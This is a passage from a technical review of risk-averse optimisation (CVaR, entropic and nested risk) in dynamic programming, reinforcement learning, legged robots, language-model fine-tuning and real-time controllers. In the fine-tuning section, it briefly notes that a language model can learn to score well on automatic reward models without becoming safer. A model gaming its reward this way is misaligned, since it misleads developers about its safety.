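This scheme can also compute the probability of staying safe. Wang and Chapman describe a recursion that multiplies the average of the next step's value by 1 if the current state is inside the permitted region and by 0 if it is outside. A trajectory that leaves the region even once scores 0, so the highest expected score is the highest probability of never leaving. The designer can then identify the starting states from which that probability is at least 0.99, for example.

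### Two risks that need only the present state

For entropic risk, the recursion barely changes:

J_t(x) = the minimum over u of { c_t(x, u) + (1/λ) ln E[exp(λ J_{t+1}(next state))] }

It works because an exponential turns sums into products. If the robot has already incurred cost y, then exp(λ(y + Z)) equals exp(λy) times exp(λZ), so the past cost multiplies every option's exponential by the same factor and cannot change their ranking. At λ = 0.1, the entropic risk is 4.94 for going and 3 for waiting, so the robot waits whether or not it met roadworks. The entropic risk of the trip is 9.20.

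In the linear systems that Jacobson studied in 1973, with quadratic costs and bell-shaped noise, the computer does not need a list of states. For a single position x, with a cost of qx² at the next step and noise of variance σ², the entropic risk of that cost is q/(1 − 2λqσ²) times x², plus a constant. This is still quadratic, so a program can work backwards through time by updating a few coefficients. With eight state variables, it would store 36 coefficients and a constant. The risk becomes infinite once λ reaches 1/(2qσ²), so the method gives no answer if the designer asks for too much caution.

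Nested risk replaces the average in the first recursion with a one-step functional such as CVaR. Because this functional is translation invariant, the program can take the current cost outside it, and the rest of the calculation again needs only the present state. With nested CVaR at α = 0.5, going has a risk of 4, because the worst half of its outcomes contains all of the 10% chance of losing 20. The robot waits, and the nested risk at the start is 13.

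### Why static CVaR needs a memory

The crossing allows four policies that react to the first stretch:

| After a clear stretch | After roadworks | Mean | Static CVaR, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Go | 7 | 13 |
| Wait | Wait | 8 | 13 |
| Wait | Go | 7.5 | 12 |
| Go | Wait | 7.5 | 13.7 |

The policy with the lowest CVaR waits after a clear stretch and goes after roadworks, although the crossing looks the same in both cases. After roadworks, the trip will be among the worst half whatever the robot does, so only the average within that half matters, and going gives the lower average. After a clear stretch, waiting keeps the total at 3, which is outside the worst half, while going could raise it to 20.

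A policy whose only input is the crossing cannot make this distinction. Wang and Chapman say that mean-variance and most expected utilities have the same difficulty.

### The primal method, step by step

The standard remedy is state augmentation, which adds a record of the past to the state. The primal method adds the cost so far. It starts from the definition of CVaR as the minimum over s of { s + E[max(Z − s, 0)] / α }. The designer minimises over both policies and s, and the two minimisations can go in either order, so the calculation can fix s first.

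1. Fix a trial threshold s. What remains is to minimise the average of max(Z − s, 0), the amount by which the total cost exceeds s.
2. Add the running cost y to the state. It starts at 0, and each step adds its own cost to it.
3. Charge nothing until the end, and then charge max(y + c_N(x) − s, 0). This depends only on the augmented state (x, y), so ordinary dynamic programming applies: J_t(x, y) is the minimum over u of E[J_{t+1}(next state, y + c_t(x, u))].
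4. Solve backwards to the start, divide the result by α and add s.
5. Repeat for other values of s and keep the policy with the smallest result.

With s = 10, the robot waits at the crossing after a clear stretch, because waiting leads to a total of 3 and no excess, while going has an average excess of 0.1 × 10 = 1. After roadworks it goes, because waiting gives an excess of 3 and going gives an average of 0.1 × 20 = 2. The average excess over both cases is 1, and 10 + 1/0.5 = 12, the lowest CVaR in the table.

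A search over s that takes only small steps can miss the optimum. At s = 12 the best policy is to always wait, and the result is 13. Every s from about 11.1 to 13 gives the same result, so a program that starts in that range and moves only when a small step brings an improvement will stop with a result one unit worse than the optimum. For any one policy, the curve of the expression against s has a single valley, but taking the lowest of several such curves can produce flat stretches and local minima above the true minimum. A designer therefore has to try values of s across the whole range.

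Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control with Static Risk Measures*, spread the final cost over the steps. Let f be the function applied to the total cost Z, such as s + max(Z − s, 0)/α. A step that raises the running cost from y to y + c is assigned the cost f(y + c) − f(y). These differences add up to f(Z) − f(0), so the augmented problem has the form of an ordinary expected-cost problem. The construction covers every functional that can be written as the minimum, over some parameters, of the expected value of f. They prove that the best policy needs no randomisation and no information about the past except the running cost.

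Mean-variance also has this form. It is the minimum over s of the average of Z + λ(Z − s)², and the best s is the mean of Z. For problems such as floods, where the peak matters more than the total, Wang and Chapman minimise the CVaR of the highest cost along the way by storing the maximum so far instead of a running sum. The maximum stays within the range of possible one-step costs however long the task lasts, while a running sum can keep growing.

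The resulting policy is tailored to one starting state and one α, because the best s depends on both. An operator who wants a more cautious robot has to search for s again.

### What the memory costs

Wang and Chapman report runtimes from earlier simulations of two systems. For a thermostat with one state variable and 12 steps, run on 4 processor cores, entropic risk took 2 minutes and CVaR took 25 minutes, about 12 times as long. For a stormwater system with two state variables and 48 steps, run on 30 cores, entropic risk took 10 minutes and CVaR took 136 hours, over 800 times as long. They had not written the code for speed, so the ratios are a rough guide, but 136 hours is a long time for a system with only two state variables.

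A computer cannot store J_t for every real-valued temperature or speed, so it stores values at grid points and interpolates between them. The effort grows fast because each added variable multiplies the number of grid points. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 grid points and three need a million. Tracking the running cost adds another variable. If it also has 100 points and the designer tries 50 values of s, minimising CVaR takes 5,000 times as much work as minimising expected cost.

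A robot and a pedestrian, each with two coordinates of position and two of velocity, give eight variables. A crude grid of 10 points per variable has 100 million states. If each state needs 100 evaluations (10 actions, each with 10 possible disturbances) and the computer performs a billion evaluations a second, a risk-neutral policy for 48 steps takes 8 minutes to compute, and a CVaR policy takes about 28 days. Doubling the number of points per variable for these eight alone multiplies both times by 256, to 34 hours and more than 19 years.

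The two factors in those figures have separate causes. Static CVaR multiplies the effort by 5,000, however many variables the system has. The factor of 256 comes from the number of variables, and it also applies to risk-neutral, entropic and nested methods when they use a grid. A faster method for CVaR would reduce only the first factor.

However, entropic risk has a drawback as a replacement. In earlier experiments, Wang and Chapman found that adjusting λ for more caution could raise both the mean and the variance of the cost.

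### The shortcut that returned the wrong policy

For several years a cheaper way of computing static CVaR seemed to be available. It uses the description of CVaR as doubt about the probabilities, in which an imaginary opponent can make any outcome up to 1/α times as likely as the model does. If the opponent makes one branch of the future ξ times as likely, only a factor of 1/(αξ) is left to use within that branch. The risk inside the branch is therefore CVaR at the level αξ. For a fixed policy,

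CVaR_α(Z) = the maximum over ξ of the sum over branches i of p_i ξ_i CVaR_{αξ_i}(Z in branch i)

where p_i is the probability of branch i, each ξ_i is between 0 and 1/α, and the p_i ξ_i add up to 1. Pflug and Pichler proved this formula, which researchers call the dual decomposition.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues turned it into an algorithm in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015). They added the current risk level to the state, in place of the running cost, and chose the best action for every combination of state and level. Because a risk level always lies between 0 and 1, whatever the units or the length of the task, the same grid works for every problem. One calculation was also supposed to give the best policy for every starting α. Other researchers built on the method, and one group used it to plan the motion of an automated vehicle among human drivers.

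Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the algorithm can give the wrong answer no matter how fine the grid is. Their counterexample needs only one decision. It uses rewards, which can be converted to costs by subtracting each one from 100.

The system starts in place 1 or place 2 with equal probability. Place 2 always costs 90. In place 1, the system can accept a fixed cost of 100 or gamble on a cost of 150 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6. At α = 0.5, the CVaR is the average cost of the worst half of cases. If the system gambles, that half consists of the 20% of all cases that cost 150 and another 30% that cost 90, so the CVaR is 114. If it accepts the fixed cost, the worst half is place 1 and the CVaR is 100, which is the lowest possible.

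The dual method gives a different number. Let w be the probability, between 0 and 1, that the opponent gives to place 1. With the certain cost, the total is 90 + 10w. With the gamble, it is 90 + 60w while w is at most 0.4, and 150 − 90w above that. The algorithm picks the action with the lower total for each w before the opponent chooses w. If the algorithm always took the certain cost, the opponent would choose w = 1, for a total of 100. But at w = 1 the algorithm switches to the gamble, which then costs only 60. The opponent does best at w = 0.6, where both actions cost 96, so the algorithm reports a CVaR of 96, which no policy achieves.

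The mistake is letting the opponent choose w before the system chooses its action. A real system has to commit to an action in place 1 without adjusting it to w, because w exists only in the calculation. Letting the opponent move first makes the risk look smaller than it is, and a finer grid does not correct this error.

The wrong number can also lead to a wrong action. In a second example, place 2 costs 200 and the system has three options in place 1 (costs here are 400 minus the reward). One option costs 400 for certain, and another costs 500 or 0 with equal probability. At α = 0.5, choosing the first gives a CVaR of 400 and choosing the second gives 350. The dual method calculates a CVaR of 300, but it never chooses the second option and returns a policy whose true CVaR is 400. Hau and colleagues show that such losses can be arbitrarily large and can occur at any α strictly between 0 and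 1.

### Why it fails, and for whom

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes*, traced the failure to contradictory requirements on the risk level. In the second example, the returned policy accepts the certain 400 if the level in place 1 is at most 0.5 and takes the third option if it is higher. The robot arrives there with a level of 0.5, so it accepts the 400. Its worst half of cases is then the whole of place 1. The opponent would have to double the probability of place 1 to give that half its full weight, but this would raise the level there to 1, at which the policy would have taken the third option. No assignment of levels fits both the worst cases and the actions that produced them, so the recursion never gives those cases their full weight.

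They also prove that the recursion never overestimates a policy's true CVaR, measured in costs. Any error therefore understates the risk, which is worse for a safety engineer than overstating it. If a policy ignores the risk level, the contradiction cannot arise, so engineers can still use the decomposition to evaluate that policy correctly.

A single calculation also cannot produce the best policy for every α. In the same example, the best option in place 1 is the certain 400 for a starting α below 0.375, the even gamble from there up to 0.6875, and the third option above that. Starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to a level of 0.5 on arrival in place 1, but each needs a different action there, so a policy based only on the place and the level cannot be right for all three. Godbout and Durand conclude that designers should compute a separate policy for each α they care about, as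 the primal method already requires.

This leaves some room for repairing the dual method. At a starting α of 0.5, a policy that takes the even gamble at levels of 0.5 and above, and the certain 400 below, has a computed value of 350, which is also its true CVaR. The algorithm rejects it because it computes a value of 300 for a worse policy. It is not known whether every problem with a single starting α has an optimal policy whose computed value equals its true CVaR, or how an algorithm could recognise one without evaluating it separately.

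### VaR and EVaR take other routes

VaR does not have this problem. To keep a cost below some threshold except with probability α, the designer can divide that probability among the branches. At the crossing with α = 0.05, the best plan assigns all of it to the branch with roadworks. The robot goes after roadworks, which happens in half of all trips and carries a 10% chance of trouble, and waits after a clear stretch. The total cost then exceeds 10 with probability 0.05, so the VaR is 10, compared with 13 for always waiting. The order of the choices does not matter here because the designer chooses both the shares and the actions, whereas with CVaR the opponent chooses the shares. Hau and colleagues prove that a recursion on the risk level finds the optimal VaR over any finite number of steps.

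A published dual method for EVaR fails more severely, because it can give the wrong value even for a fixed policy. In an example from Hau and colleagues, restated in costs, the cost is 0 or 1 with equal probability and α is 0.75. The method gives about 0.67, which is the CVaR, while the true EVaR is about 0.86.

But EVaR does not need a dual method. Because it is built from entropic risk, a designer can fix λ, solve the entropic recursion on the original state, add ln(1/α)/λ, and repeat for other values of λ, keeping the smallest result. The order of minimising over policies and over λ doesn't matter. If each run took the 10 minutes that entropic risk needed for the stormwater system, 50 values of λ would take a little over 8 hours, compared with 136 hours for CVaR. Since CVaR never exceeds EVaR, the result is also an upper bound on the policy's CVaR. At the crossing with α = 0.5, this method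 gives a policy of always waiting, whose EVaR and CVaR are both 13, one unit above the best CVaR of 12.

### What is impossible and what is only expensive

These refutations don't apply to the primal method, which finds the optimal static CVaR if the computer can store the running cost exactly. Exact storage can be very difficult. If the possible costs at successive steps are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the number of different totals can double at every step and reach 280 trillion after 48 steps.

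Rounding the costs removes that obstacle with a small loss of accuracy. Suppose that every step costs between 0 and 1 and the designer rounds each cost to the nearest multiple of 1/48. Over 48 steps, the total changes by at most 0.5. Because CVaR is monotone and translation invariant, it also changes by at most 0.5, so the policy computed from the rounded costs has a CVaR at most 1 higher than the best policy's. This takes about 2,300 values of the running cost. Keeping the same accuracy over twice as many steps takes four times as many values, which is manageable. Optimising static CVaR for a system with few states is therefore feasible, though it takes a lot of computation.

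All of this assumes that the designer knows the transition probabilities. If only a simulator is available, the designer can sample next states for every state and action, estimate the probabilities, and solve the estimated model. Chávez and Li prove that a number of samples proportional to S × A × T⁴ × L² / ε², apart from logarithmic factors, is enough to come within ε of the best static risk. Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, T the number of steps, and L the steepest slope of the function f applied to the total cost.

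For the plain average, L is 1, and the formula matches the best possible rate for risk-neutral problems. For CVaR, L is 1/α, so at α = 0.02 this general bound on the number of samples is 2,500 times the risk-neutral one. Fewer samples may be enough, since this is an upper bound, but some increase is expected because only one simulated trip in fifty falls in the tail. The dependence on T drops from T⁴ to T² if the designer measures the error as a fraction of the largest possible total.

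For some static functionals, no number of samples is enough to estimate the risk. Chávez and Li study risks defined as the highest average cost over an ambiguity set, where a penalty function limits how far each probability may depart from the model. They show that the problem becomes statistically intractable unless the penalty grows faster than linearly with the departure. Under total variation, a common measure of distance between distributions, the opponent can move a fixed share of probability, say 5%, onto any possible outcome, however unlikely. An accident with a true probability of one in a billion then contributes 5% of its cost to the risk, but a million simulated trips will almost certainly not include one. CVaR avoids this problem because it never multiplies a probability by more than 1/α, and so does EVaR, because it is based on relative entropy, whose penalty grows fast enough.

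The need for data and the need for computation differ most in systems with continuous states, such as positions and speeds. Chávez and Li consider systems whose random disturbances do not depend on the state or the action, so one set of sampled disturbances serves for every state. In their bound for evaluating a sufficiently smooth policy, the number of samples grows roughly in proportion to the number of state variables. By their formula, going from two variables to eight would take about three times as many samples ((8 + 1)/(2 + 1)). On a grid with 100 points per variable, the same change multiplies the number of states by a trillion.

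## Can cautious behaviour be learned from samples in large systems?

Exact methods rely on grids that become unmanageable in large systems. Reinforcement learning avoids these grids through function approximation, which replaces the table of stored values with a formula. The formula takes a state and returns an estimated future cost, or a probability for each action. It may be a weighted sum of a few features or a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A program runs trials, usually in a simulator, and adjusts the parameters after each batch. Each adjustment also changes the output for similar states, so the program doesn't have to visit most states.

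In exchange, the designer usually gives up any guarantee of finding the best policy. The formula can also be badly wrong in states that few trials have reached, which is a particular problem for risk-averse learning because the costs that matter most come from rare events.

### Learning from the worst trials

The most popular way to minimise CVaR in reinforcement learning is the policy gradient, according to Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. The policy is a formula with parameters θ that gives each action u a probability π_θ(u | x) in state x. One update works as follows:

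1. Run N trials with the current policy and record the total cost Z_i of each.
2. Keep the αN trials with the highest costs. The lowest cost among them, v, is an estimate of the VaR.
3. For each of these trials, compute the excess Z_i − v.
4. Change θ so that the actions taken in these trials become less likely, in proportion to the excess.

In symbols, the program moves θ a small step against the direction

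(1/αN) × the sum over the worst trials of (Z_i − v) × the sum over steps t of ∇ ln π_θ(u_t | x_t)

where ∇ ln π_θ(u_t | x_t) is the change in θ that most increases the probability of the action taken at step t. If v is 40, a trial that cost 100 has a weight of 60 and one that cost 45 has a weight of 5.

With 1,000 trials and α = 0.05, the program learns from 50 trials and discards 950. It therefore needs about 20 times as many trials as a risk-neutral method to learn from the same number. The policy also normally depends only on the current state, whereas the best policy for static CVaR often must also depend on the cost accumulated so far.

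### When the successes are thrown away

Greenberg and colleagues found a second fault, which they call "blindness to success". They demonstrate it in a simulated maze where each step costs 1, up to a limit of 32, and reaching the target earns 16. The short path passes a zone where, in 20% of trials, a guard demands a random payment that averages 32. The payment averages 6.4 over all trials on this path, but about 76 over the worst 5%. The short path therefore has the lower average cost, but a longer path around the zone has the lower CVaR at α = 0.05.

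The standard method never learned to take the long path. During training, the agent took it in up to half of the trials in a batch, but the program discarded all of those trials because none was among the worst 5%. In most updates, the worst trials were those in which the agent wandered until time ran out without reaching the guard or the target. These trials all had a cost of exactly 32. Since v was then also 32, every excess was zero and the parameters did not change.

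Larger batches do not solve this problem. Suppose that a quarter of the trials end at the same highest cost, α is 0.05 and each batch has 400 trials. The program can learn from a batch only if fewer than 5% of its trials end that way. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the chance of this happening even once in a million updates is below one in ten million, and their bound shrinks as the batch grows.

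Their remedy has two parts. The first is a schedule that starts training at α = 1, which uses every trial, and lowers α steadily until it reaches the target 80% of the way through. With a target of 0.05, the program still uses the worst 52.5% of trials when training is 40% complete. The second is a sampler that makes dangerous conditions more common in training, here by raising the probability of a guard and the size of the payment. To correct for this, the program gives less weight to trials from over-represented conditions.

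In the maze, the program learned the long path only with both the sampler and the schedule. With the sampler alone, it still did not observe the long path. With the schedule alone, it observed the long path but settled on the short one, because early training was too close to risk-neutral.

Greenberg and colleagues also tested a driving game in which a car follows an erratic leader for 30 seconds. The leader makes 20 random choices per trip, each with a 0.2% chance of being an emergency brake, so about 4% of trips include one. At α = 0.01, the standard method learned from only 4 trials in each batch of 400 and ended with a higher CVaR of the cost than a risk-neutral policy. The combined method reduced this CVaR by 28% compared with both, and its car stayed farther behind the leader. In a third task, allocating computer servers, the standard method always ran eight servers, whereas the combined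 method ran five and added more when demand peaked.

These figures come from separate test trials, so the researchers measured the tail as well as optimising it. However, all the trials were simulated, and the sampler needs some control over the conditions. A designer can easily make a simulated leader brake more often, but on a public road can do so only indirectly, for example by collecting more data at dangerous hours.

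### Using every trial

*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) offers a more recent remedy that does not need this control. CVaR at level α is the average of the VaRs at all levels between 0 and α. Unlike CVaR, VaR can be optimised by a recursion on the risk level that uses every trial, so the method adds a VaR update to the usual CVaR update. Both updates target the same quantity, so combining them does not change the objective.

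For the VaR update, a neural network predicts the quantiles of the remaining cost in each state. Take the cost that should be exceeded with probability 0.1. In the simplest version, an action receives a credit of 0.1 when it leads to a lower cost than this and a penalty of 0.9 when it leads to a higher one. If the action exceeds the predicted cost exactly 10% of the time, the credits and penalties cancel. An action that exceeds it less often becomes more likely to be chosen. Successful trials now affect the policy, though each has a small effect.

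Luo and Delage tested the method on three simulated tasks, with only 20 trials per update. At α = 0.1 and 0.2, the levels they used, the ordinary CVaR update uses two and four of those trials respectively. In a maze similar to Greenberg and colleagues', the ordinary method failed to learn a reasonable policy, while the new one quickly settled on the safe path. Return capping, a rival method that also uses every trial, achieved good average results but did not find the safe path in every run. In a task where a spacecraft receives a large random bonus or penalty for landing on the right, only the new method landed on the left almost every time. In the third task, balancing a pole, the ordinary method learned to avoid the risky region, but slowly.

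Counting safe paths and left-hand landings is a useful check of whether the policy is cautious, because it does not rely on a noisy estimate of the tail. But Luo and Delage chose and modified these tasks to make cautious behaviour obvious. They left out some harder simulated robots because a policy could score well there by wandering near the starting point. They also did not compare their method with Greenberg and colleagues', which needs control over the environment. It is unknown whether the VaR update on its own always converges to the best policy. The results show that the method can repair a known failure in small tasks, but give little evidence about machines with many joints and sensors.

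### Learning the whole cost distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the full distribution of the remaining cost for each state and action. A common version uses quantile regression. To learn the cost exceeded 10% of the time, the program raises its prediction with a weight of 0.9 when the observed cost is higher and lowers it with a weight of 0.1 when the observed cost is lower. The prediction settles where 10% of costs lie above it. Learning many such quantiles at once approximates the full distribution. The program can learn before a trial ends by adding the cost of one step to the distribution it already predicts for the next state.

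A designer can then compute the CVaR of each action from its predicted distribution and have the robot take the action with the lowest CVaR. In general, this minimises neither static nor nested CVaR, even if the predicted distributions are perfect.

In the earlier crossing example, with α = 0.5, going has a CVaR of 4 and waiting has a CVaR of 3, so a robot that follows the distributional rule always waits. Its static CVaR over the whole trip is then 13, but a policy that goes after roadworks achieves 12, so the rule does not optimise static CVaR. The rule does not minimise nested CVaR either. In the example of the three safeguards, joint failure has a static CVaR of 0.0025 at α = 0.05 but a nested CVaR of 1. Suppose the robot can pay 0.5 at the start to avoid the danger. It would pay if it minimised nested CVaR, but under the distributional rule it does not. The rule behaves like Gagne and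 Dayan's agent that recomputed ordinary CVaR at every square, and it can abandon its own plans in the same way.

The robot can do better by tracking the cost so far and using the predicted distributions to compare each action's average excess over a threshold, as in the primal method. For VaR, Luo and Delage describe a similar procedure that subtracts each cost from the tracked quantile as the robot incurs it, then looks up the risk level that matches the remainder. This works in problems small enough for a table, but they warn that it can be difficult with function approximation. Greenberg and colleagues add that distributional methods for CVaR can overlook successful strategies.

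Engineers can also use a learned distribution for the average task cost and handle safety separately. In *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control*, Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated wheeled robot to reach a random goal while avoiding obstacles and restricted areas. They separated the cost of safety violations from the cost of being far from the goal, and added a penalty based on the CVaR of the violations. The robot reached the goal more often and had fewer collisions than it did with risk-neutral versions of the method.

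The program estimates the CVaR in that penalty from stored training data, replacing each observed cost with a small bell curve. This smoothing spreads out the distribution and raises its CVaR. With curves of fixed width, more data cannot remove this error, so the collision count is better evidence of safety than the estimated CVaR.

### A fleet with too many states to list

Nested risk suits function approximation better, because its recursion needs only the present state. *Risk-Averse Learning by Temporal Difference Methods with Markov Risk Measures* (Köse and Ruszczyński, 2021) used it to direct 200 vehicles among 50 locations with random demand for transport. The state is the number of vehicles at each location, and there are far too many possible states to store in a table. The paper reports about 10⁴²⁷, but its formula, the number of ways to divide 200 identical vehicles among 50 locations,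 gives about 3 × 10⁵².

Their program replaces the table with 50 weights, each giving the value of having a vehicle at one location. At every stage, it samples four possible demands, uses linear programming to find the best vehicle movements for each, and computes the mean-upper-semideviation of the four costs. It then adjusts the weights slightly to bring its predicted value for the current state closer to this result.

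Four samples are enough because the errors average out over thousands of small adjustments. But a bias remains, since for bell-shaped costs the semideviation of four samples is about 13% too low on average. Köse and Ruszczyński handle this by treating the expected four-sample result as the risk functional itself. This makes the mathematics sound, but the functional is a little less cautious than the designer's original.

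In many of the tested settings, the risk-averse program earned a higher average profit than the risk-neutral one over 20,000 stages. This is surprising because only the risk-neutral program was designed to maximise the average. The suggested explanation is that risk aversion made the method less sensitive to errors in the approximation.

Köse and Ruszczyński could check the approximation errors only in a much smaller problem, with 12 vehicles, 3 locations and 91 states, where a full table was feasible. They call the approximation "rather crude" for both programs, and the risk-neutral program's final error was twice as large as the risk-averse program's. The risk-neutral policy earned less than a simple rule that ignored the future, while the risk-averse policy earned slightly more than that rule. No one knows how large the error is in the full problem. Köse and Ruszczyński also compared the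 distribution of profits over 207 short runs, and the risk-averse program did better early in training. They do not report how close its final policy comes to the lowest possible nested risk.

Their proof of convergence covers the evaluation of a fixed policy, but the program in the large experiment changed its policy while evaluating it. The proof also requires future costs to be discounted heavily enough. With the degree of risk aversion they used, this condition is guaranteed only if each stage's costs count for less than about 71% of the previous stage's. Two of their three settings, 80% and 95%, exceed this. The experiment shows that nested-risk learning can produce useful decisions on an enormous problem, but not that those decisions are nearly optimal.

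### Choosing the risk level while a robot walks

A designer who trains a robot in a simulator has to pick α before knowing what ground the robot will walk on. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) trained several policies for a four-legged robot and let it choose among them as it walked. Five were risk-averse, with α from 0.05 to 0.75, and one was risk-neutral, trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that limits the size of each update.

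The risk-averse policies maximise the average reward subject to a limit on CVaR, so successful trials still affect them. The program keeps moving this limit towards the current VaR. Since a policy's CVaR is normally worse than its VaR, the finished policy will generally not meet the limit. The constraint is meant to keep improving the tail during training, not to guarantee a particular level of safety. Training used 2,048 simulated robots on flat ground and took about 15 minutes on one workstation.

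Zeng and Dixit then measured average and tail performance in eight simulated conditions not used in training, with 1,000 parallel simulations of each policy. In two of them, drifting sensor errors and delayed commands, the policy with α = 0.05 scored nearly twice as high as PPO on both measures. Smaller values of α also did better on rough ground and when something pushed the robot. However, α = 0.25 was best with altered friction or outdated observations, and PPO was best on a slope and with altered motor settings.

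They also ran three of the policies on a real Unitree Go2 robot, 15 times each on three surfaces. The table gives the success rate, with the average reward per second in brackets.

| Surface | α = 0.05 | α = 0.25 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 100% (1.05) | 100% (1.31) | 100% (1.35) |
| Ramp | 55% (0.95) | 70% (1.32) | 30% (1.18) |
| Turf with hidden soft cones | 85% (1.01) | 60% (1.14) | 55% (1.09) |

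Some of the caution carried over to hardware. PPO had the lowest success rate on both difficult surfaces, and the most cautious policy was the most reliable on the turf. On the ramp, though, that policy took such short steps that it failed to climb about 30% of the time. The turf success rates of 85% and 55% correspond to roughly 13 and 8 successes out of 15, and a gap that large would occur about one time in ten between two equally reliable policies. Fifteen runs are too few to measure the worst 5% of outcomes, so the hardware tests provide evidence about falls and failed climbs but cannot estimate CVaR. To measure its speed, the robot relied on a laboratory motion-capture system that it would not have outdoors.

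Zeng and Dixit used a bandit algorithm to choose a policy online. It gives each policy a score equal to its average reward so far plus an uncertainty bonus that shrinks as the robot tries that policy more often. The robot runs the highest-scoring policy for a short period, then updates its score. In seven trials per surface, the algorithm settled on PPO on flat ground and α = 0.25 on the ramp, both within about two minutes.

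On the turf, the algorithm ruled out α = 0.05, which had an 85% success rate, and divided its choices almost equally between the other two policies, which had success rates of 60% and 55%, because they earned more reward per second. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that the algorithm does not account for risk when it chooses. This is a serious flaw in a method meant to adapt a robot's caution. The algorithm also has to try every policy, including the fragile ones, before it can reject any. That may be acceptable for a robot alone in a field, but much less so for one walking among people.

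### Fine-tuning language models against their worst answers

Researchers have also applied the CVaR policy gradient to language models, which are much larger systems. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers commonly fine-tune a model by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model, trained on people's preferences, scores each answer. They usually aim for a high average score, which means many good answers can offset a few harmful ones.

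Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, instead trained models to improve the worst-scoring part of each batch. They adapted Greenberg and colleagues' schedule, beginning with whole batches and gradually narrowing to the prompts with the worst results. They also started from a model fine-tuned on positive text, so that it would produce some good answers to learn from. They trained GPT-2 and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J to complete film reviews positively and to continue offensive text without toxicity.

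With GPT-2, risk-averse fine-tuning scored better than ordinary fine-tuning on film reviews and on one of the toxicity tasks, especially for the most negative or toxic prompts. A better score did not always mean a better continuation. When one prompt called a film awful and its plot stupid and broke off at "The acting", the risk-averse model continued "was fantastic and I loved", which raised the sentiment score but made the review contradict itself.

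A model trained this way has a fixed α. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained a single model that takes α as an input, so an operator can change α without retraining. A small network converts α into a mixture of five sets of adjustments to the model's parameters. This adds about 1% more parameters and 8% more training time. They trained at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at values in between. Their main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model with 70 million parameters, and further tests used models with up to eight billion.

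The table shows their results on a task that penalises harmful answers. Each number is the average safety score of the worst fraction α of answers, and higher is safer.

| Model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, trained at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Fixed, trained at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Adjustable | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |
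| A separate fixed model for each level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |

The adjustable model nearly matches the separate models, but so does the fixed model trained at α = 0.1. Its scores are within 0.1 of the adjustable model's at every level, a smaller difference than the variation of about 0.2 between training runs. On this task, an operator could use the most cautious model all the time with almost no loss in score. Adjustability helped more with film reviews, where the adjustable model scored 0.90 at α = 0.8 and the most cautious fixed model scored 0.79, although those results varied more between runs.

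The result also depends on how the tail is defined. Liu and colleagues compute the CVaR of the answers to each prompt and then average over prompts. Suppose a model's answers to 99 prompts are always harmless, with a cost of 0, and its answers to the hundredth always have a cost of 100. The average of the separate CVaRs is 1 for any α, the same as the mean cost, whereas the CVaR of all the answers pooled together is 100 at α = 0.01. Averaging over prompts therefore guards against an occasional bad answer to an ordinary question, but it can overlook a rare question that always gets a bad answer.

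Liu and colleagues measured the tail, including at risk levels they had not used in training. However, the scores came from automatic reward or cost models, and a language model can learn to score well on these without becoming safer. As a cross-check, they had a different language model judge the answers. At α = 0.2 on the safety task, it chose the separate fixed model over the adjustable one in 56.4% of comparisons, and it rated the adjustable model far above the original. No people judged the answers, so whether human readers would see the same improvement is untested. The smallest α in training was 0.1, which covers the worst tenth of answers. A harmful answer that appears once in 100,000 would almost never occur in a training batch, and it would barely change the CVaR at α = 0.1 unless its cost were enormous.

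## How is risk-averse optimisation used in controllers that run in real time?

The methods described so far do most of their computing before the machine moves. A robot among people or vehicles also needs a controller that chooses a new command many times a second from the latest measurements. The controller has no time to solve the whole task, so it plans a second or so ahead, carries out the start of the plan, and plans again. The quantity at risk is usually how close the robot may come to something in the next second, rather than the total cost of a trip.

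### One control cycle

Suppose that the delivery robot updates its command ten times a second. Each cycle has six steps:

1. The sensors estimate the positions and speeds of the robot and the pedestrian.
2. A prediction model generates samples of where the pedestrian could be at each of the next 20 steps.
3. For a candidate plan, the controller gives each sample a loss, which is the required clearance minus the distance between robot and pedestrian. A positive loss means that they are too close.
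4. A risk functional turns the losses at each step into one number. With 100 samples and α = 0.05, CVaR is the average of the five largest losses.
5. The controller looks for steering and acceleration commands that make good progress while keeping the risk low.
6. The robot applies the first command only, and the cycle starts again.

If the loss in step 3 counts clearance as negative overlap, a CVaR limit of zero can accept a plan that collides in some samples. For example, if one sample in the tail overlaps the robot by 0.1 m and another clears it by 0.2 m, their average loss is −0.05 m. *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (2026) sets the loss to zero wherever there is no violation, so spare clearance in one sample cannot cancel a collision in another.

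CVaR estimates are also unreliable when they use few samples. With ten samples at α = 0.05, the estimate is the worst sample. For a bell-shaped error, this averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, while the true CVaR is 2.06, and the estimate varies by about 0.6 from one cycle to the next. In *Sample-efficient risk-aware trajectory optimization leveraging maximum mean discrepancy*, Sharma (2026) ran driving simulations with only two samples. The estimated CVaR jumped so sharply between cycles that the vehicle often got stuck behind an obstacle and eventually hit it. More samples would steady the estimate, but checking every sample for collisions is the slowest part of the calculation. Sharma instead selects a small set of representative samples and compares the whole distribution of their violations with a distribution that has no violations.

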